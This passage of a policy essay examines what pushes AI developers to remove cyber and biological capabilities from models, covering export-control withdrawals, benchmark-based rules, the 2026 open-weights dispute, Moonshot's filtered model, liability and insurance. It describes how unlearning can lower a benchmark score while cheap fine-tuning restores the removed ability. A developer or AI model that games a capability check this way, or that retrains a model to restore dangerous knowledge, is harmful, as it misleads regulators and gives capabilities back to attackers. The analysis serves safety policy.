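Compute thresholds also miss the biological models for which filtering is the main safeguard. By the same formula, the largest version of the genome model Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion nucleotides of training data, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

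California's threshold may change. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Any change would require the legislature to act.

### The events of June 2026

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

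Eleven days later the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Washington "switched off" the company's most powerful model. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the administration had in effect created a licensing system.

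The risk of a government order gives developers a commercial reason to ship models with weaker dangerous capabilities. A company loses sales each day the government keeps its model off the market, and its customers may move to a rival. Anthropic had to withdraw two models, but not Opus 4.8, which it had not trained on cyber tasks. If weaker hacking ability makes a government order less likely, leaving out some training could be an inexpensive way to protect sales.

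A developer can remove capabilities to reduce its risk of a government order only if it knows what the government objects to. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. A company could remove a valuable capability and still face an order because of another one, or because its model was the most capable available.

The return of Anthropic's models also gives no sign that the government wanted capabilities removed. Nineteen days is too short to pretrain a leading model again on filtered data, so filtering cannot have been the condition for their return. In that time, the company could have changed its classifiers or access rules, or made smaller changes to the weights.

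The dates rule out the June events as the original cause of Anthropic's approach to cyber training:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic says it tried to reduce the cyber abilities of Opus 4.7 |
| 28 May | Anthropic publishes the system card for Opus 4.8, which it did not train on cyber tasks |
| 1 June | The White House issues the executive order |
| 12 June | The government forces Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
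| 1 July | Both models return |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Opus 5, again without deliberate cyber training |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, with no such statement in its system card |

Anthropic may have expected government action, and the withdrawal may have persuaded it to keep the policy for Opus 5. But by September it was selling an Opus model that matched its strongest earlier model on cyber tests. If the withdrawal gave Anthropic a reason to hold back cyber capabilities, general progress and commercial demand soon outweighed it.

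OpenAI also built its weapons filter before the EU code and California's law, so neither could have required it. The company made the filter for GPT-4o, whose system card came out in 2024, a year before both. OpenAI may still have had future regulation in mind.

### Proposals and best practice

OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the day after the executive order. The plan names cyber-offence and biological misuse among the dangers that justify national oversight. Khan notes that two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had a draft of a bipartisan bill, the Great American AI Act, at the same time.

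Some proposals would tie safeguards to how hazardous a model or its data is. The Biosecurity Data Levels described earlier do this for data on viruses. For general-purpose models, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, published a sample safety framework that companies can adapt. It includes risk tiers and draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that following it would not necessarily reduce risks to an acceptable level.

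Tiers like these would give developers a reason to remove a dangerous ability if models without it needed fewer other safeguards. The strength of that reason would depend on what each tier required. If developers could meet the highest tier's requirements with classifiers, most closed-model developers would probably add them and keep the ability. But if that tier required developers to withhold the weights, an open-weight developer would have a strong reason to get its model into a lower tier.

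Britain's approach is voluntary, and the UK AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce. In October 2026 the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry. Two weeks later it published the study of filtering in protein models, so it has the expertise to write guidance on removing capabilities and evidence of how easily people can restore them.

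Guidance of this kind can gain some legal force through other countries' laws. California and New York require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. If developers came to agree that open-weight models should be trained on filtered data, a company that skipped filtering would have more to explain in its framework.

Developers have not yet reached that consensus. The EU code defines a best practice as one that developers accept as among the most effective. The Frontier Model Forum has called unlearning exploratory, and few developers have disclosed that they filter weapons material out of their training data.

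### Designing a rule that rewards removal

A regulator could reward removal by letting a developer skip some tests on subjects its model knows little about. It could also approve the release of a model's weights more quickly if the developer had removed the most dangerous abilities. Either reward would help offset the cost of filtering and any loss of useful knowledge. Both would require a way to check that the abilities are gone.

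A benchmark score is the easiest check to run, but it could reward the wrong method. Suppose a regulator approved open release for any model that scored below 35% on the biology questions in WMDP. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B, which scored 29.9%, would pass, while the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which scored 39.9%, would fail.

The regulator would have approved the RMU model, the more dangerous of the two. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples raised its score to 61.6%, higher than the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's 52.8%. The filtered model withstood far more retraining, and part of its score probably came from skill at multiple-choice tests. A developer that knew about the 35% rule would have little reason to pay for filtering when a short round of unlearning could produce a lower score.

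Secret questions would make it harder to train a model for the test, but they would not solve this problem, since unlearning lowered scores on Li and colleagues' unpublished questions too. The regulator would need to attack the model first and then test it. A rule of this kind could require that

max S(a) ≤ T, over all attacks a that cost no more than B,

where S(a) is the model's score after attack a, T is the highest acceptable score and B is the attacker's budget. The EU code's reference to fine-tuning attacks points in this direction, but the code sets no values for T or B. Nobody can try every attack, so in practice the regulator would have to settle for the best ones that skilled testers could find.

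Choosing the budget, B, would be difficult. If it were $1,000 of computing, every filtered model whose recovery cost researchers have estimated would probably fail, so the rule would encourage developers to withhold their weights instead of filtering their data. If it were $10, many filtered models would pass, but the rule would offer little protection against anyone willing to spend $100. A regulator could include the cost of finding suitable training data in the budget, which would favour filtering more until someone published a good dataset.

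The score would also need to measure what the model can do when it has documents and web search, or developers would get credit for removing knowledge that an attacker could easily supply.

The regulator would also have to measure useful abilities, or a developer could pass by making its model bad at biology in general. That would be a poor result for public health, and the EU drafters hoped to avoid it when they asked for methods that spare beneficial medicine.

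A rule could instead compare the attacked model with the best open-weight model already available. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar with gpt-oss. Such a rule would reward removal only when a release would otherwise give attackers something new, which is when removal matters most. But each approved model would raise the baseline for the next. If every release were allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase could become large without any developer breaking the rule.

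## Do the public, customers and courts give developers a reason to remove capabilities?

No developer is known to have removed a capability because of public opinion, customers or the threat of a lawsuit. The closest case is that of Moonshot, a Chinese company that filtered hacking material out of an open-weight model's training data in 2026, a few months after US officials were reported to be considering a ban on Chinese models. Customers mostly discourage removal, because security teams and scientists want the abilities it would take away. Liability could become a strong incentive, but the argument for that is still mostly theoretical.

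### What the polls ask

Polls show that Americans worry about dangerous uses of AI and want safety rules. The examples below come from Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Question, shortened | Result |
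|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Could people use AI dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or for blackmail? | 63% yes, 17% no |
| ARI, May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | If experts found that a new AI system posed a serious cyber or biological threat, should the government be able to delay its release "until those risks are addressed"? | 81% yes, 8% no |
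| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No regulation, or mandatory guardrails, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons"? | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |

None of these questions is about removing an ability. Someone who wants guardrails against bioweapons might be satisfied with refusal training, a classifier or data filtering. The ARI question comes closest, since removing the ability would address the risk, but adding a classifier might too. The questions also leave out the possible drawbacks of removal, such as making a model less useful for medical research.

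The wording of poll questions also affects support. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. It was highest when the question offered a choice between guardrails and no regulation, and lowest when a question about government testing included critics' objections.

The Quinnipiac poll found that 52% of Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own. Removing dangerous capabilities addresses the more common worry. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a company saying it had removed a capability might not reassure many people.

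These polls do not cover open release either. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a survey that did, but its respondents were AI experts, who were split on whether to ban future open-source models "that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction". A developer could avoid a ban worded like that by removing this ability from its models.

### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

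In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) says national security officials were alarmed by its combination of strong coding, open weights and few guardrails. NIST, the US standards agency, had K3 attack a simulated company network, and the model completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had also completed the attack, the best in 7 of 10 attempts, but a closed model's developer can cut off a user who misuses it.

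Reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models appeared around 20 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on a trade blacklist the year before, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had now raised the possibility of sanctions.

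On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that no developer can control a model's weights after release, but argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition and let many researchers look for flaws. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

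Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's statement on open weights that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

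Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its own business. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, claimed that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow (Fortune, 2026). In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Masnick also rejects the idea that distillation is theft, and argues that restricting open models would lead developers around the world to build on non-American ones.

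Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was the goal. The testing proposals he supported would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption addresses part of the concern about competition, but applying the same test to all other models could still favour closed ones. If classifiers count towards passing, a closed model can pass with its dangerous abilities intact, while an open-weight model has to be safe without classifiers.

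The letter's supporters also have commercial interests, though neither side's interests show whether its argument is right. Tom's Hardware notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models.

### Removal as a route to open release

Amodei's position implies a compromise in which developers may publish a model's weights if the model lacks dangerous capabilities. He mentioned research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer. He probably meant GRAM, which has modules that a developer could delete before publishing the weights. But the compromise would work only if retraining couldn't restore the removed capabilities, and people can easily reverse current removal methods.

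The compromise seems easier to reach for biology than for hacking. The letter's argument about defenders mainly concerns cybersecurity, where a company can use the same model to find and fix its own flaws. Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders even there, and expects them to fare worse in biology, because an attacker might make a virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. Few users of an open model need help with dangerous viruses, but many need help with software security.

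A Chinese developer could remove every dangerous ability from its model and still face sanctions for distillation, which is training on the outputs of another model. American officials also objected to Chinese companies doing this with American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative regards the practice as a form of intellectual property theft.

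### Moonshot's filtered model

On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers. Moonshot said the model kept its general coding skills.

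Moonshot also compared the model with a similar version that had not had this treatment, which no other chatbot developer in the earlier table is known to have done for a released model. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the other version 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor. The comparison does not show whether the missing text or the missing practice tasks caused the difference, or how easily someone could retrain the model.

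Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a fairly weak limit if the frontier includes closed models. Attackers can't freely use a closed model guarded by classifiers, so an open model can fall short of the frontier and still give them capabilities they didn't have before.

It is unclear whether outside pressure caused the change. The timing fits, since Moonshot had been at the centre of the July dispute. China had also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before the announcement, but Moonshot must have done most of the training by then. It may have acted out of concern about misuse, to protect its access to foreign markets, or to get ahead of regulation at home.

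### Customers and security professionals

Customers rarely have a reason to pay for removal. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions loses nothing if the model knows no virology, but it gains almost nothing either, because most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be victims of an attack. Only customers who need the missing knowledge are likely to notice that it is gone.

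Security professionals make this case most clearly. CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, was among the first to sign the July letter, which argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. That is a reason not to release only models with weakened hacking skills. Moonshot said that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems. Removing too much cyber knowledge would reduce that benefit.

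Biologists have made similar complaints about blocked answers. After they objected to the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing them to make them less restrictive. This is the clearest example of customers influencing a safeguard.

Some users of open models care more about being able to change them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Such users would be much better off with a model that lacks some abilities than with a ban. A security company could also retrain an open model on the missing material, and would benefit from the low cost as much as an attacker does.

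### Liability for a safeguard left out

If someone used a model in an attack, the victims could sue its developer for negligence. They might argue that the developer knew about data filtering and should have used it. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so for filtering the comparison becomes

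B < (P₀ − P₁) · L,

where P₀ is the probability of the harm without the filter and P₁ is the probability with it.

Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion in damage. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. The same share of the $72 million training run priced earlier is about $600,000, so the developer should filter if doing so lowers the probability of the attack by more than 0.006 percentage points. The burden also includes any loss of useful abilities. If filtering also cost the developer $50 million in sales, the developer should filter only if doing so lowered the probability by more than about 0.5 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so the outcome would depend largely on which experts the court believed.

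A developer could not defend itself just by showing that few of its competitors filter their training data. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. The court held the tugboats' owner liable even though most of the industry had not adopted radios. OpenAI and Moonshot have filtered training data for open-weight models, which makes it harder for another developer to call the precaution impractical.

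A similar argument applies under product liability law. Courts in many US states consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and a filtered version of the same model could be that alternative. In 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead after a teenager's death. That case was about how a chatbot treated a user, so it is little guide to how courts would handle claims about a model's dangerous knowledge.

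How these principles would apply to an unfiltered model is a matter of theory. The victims would have to show that filtering would probably have prevented the attack. The developer could reply that the attacker would have got around filtering by retraining the model for $50, giving it the relevant papers or using another model. It could also argue that the harm was caused by the attacker's crime rather than its own decision not to filter, though this would be harder to argue if it had warned of such misuse.

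The developer of a closed model can also cite its classifiers in its defence. Victims could use a post like Jerry Wei's, about Anthropic's choice, as evidence that a company knew about filtering, but the company could use it as evidence that it had weighed the options and reasonably chosen another safeguard. An open-weight developer that neither filtered its data nor used another lasting safeguard would have a weaker defence.

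Public opinion might matter more in court than elsewhere, because American juries often decide whether a company was careless. In FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, 72% preferred a statement that the builders of AI must be responsible for the harms it causes. Another 15% preferred a statement in favour of narrower liability, which included a warning that harsh penalties would push innovation elsewhere.

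Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $20 billion would lose no more from an attack that causes $200 billion in damage than from one that causes $20 billion.

### Insurance

In principle, insurers could turn this distant threat into a regular cost by charging developers less for cover if they remove dangerous abilities. If removal lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion claim from 0.2% to 0.1%, the insurer's expected yearly cost would fall from $2 million to $1 million, and it could pass on part of the saving. But insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, from which they can learn little about kinds of attack that have not yet happened.

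Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A blanket exclusion gives a developer no reason to remove a capability, because the developer gets no cover either way. A discount for removal would create an incentive, but checking that the capability was gone would be as hard for an insurer as for a regulator.
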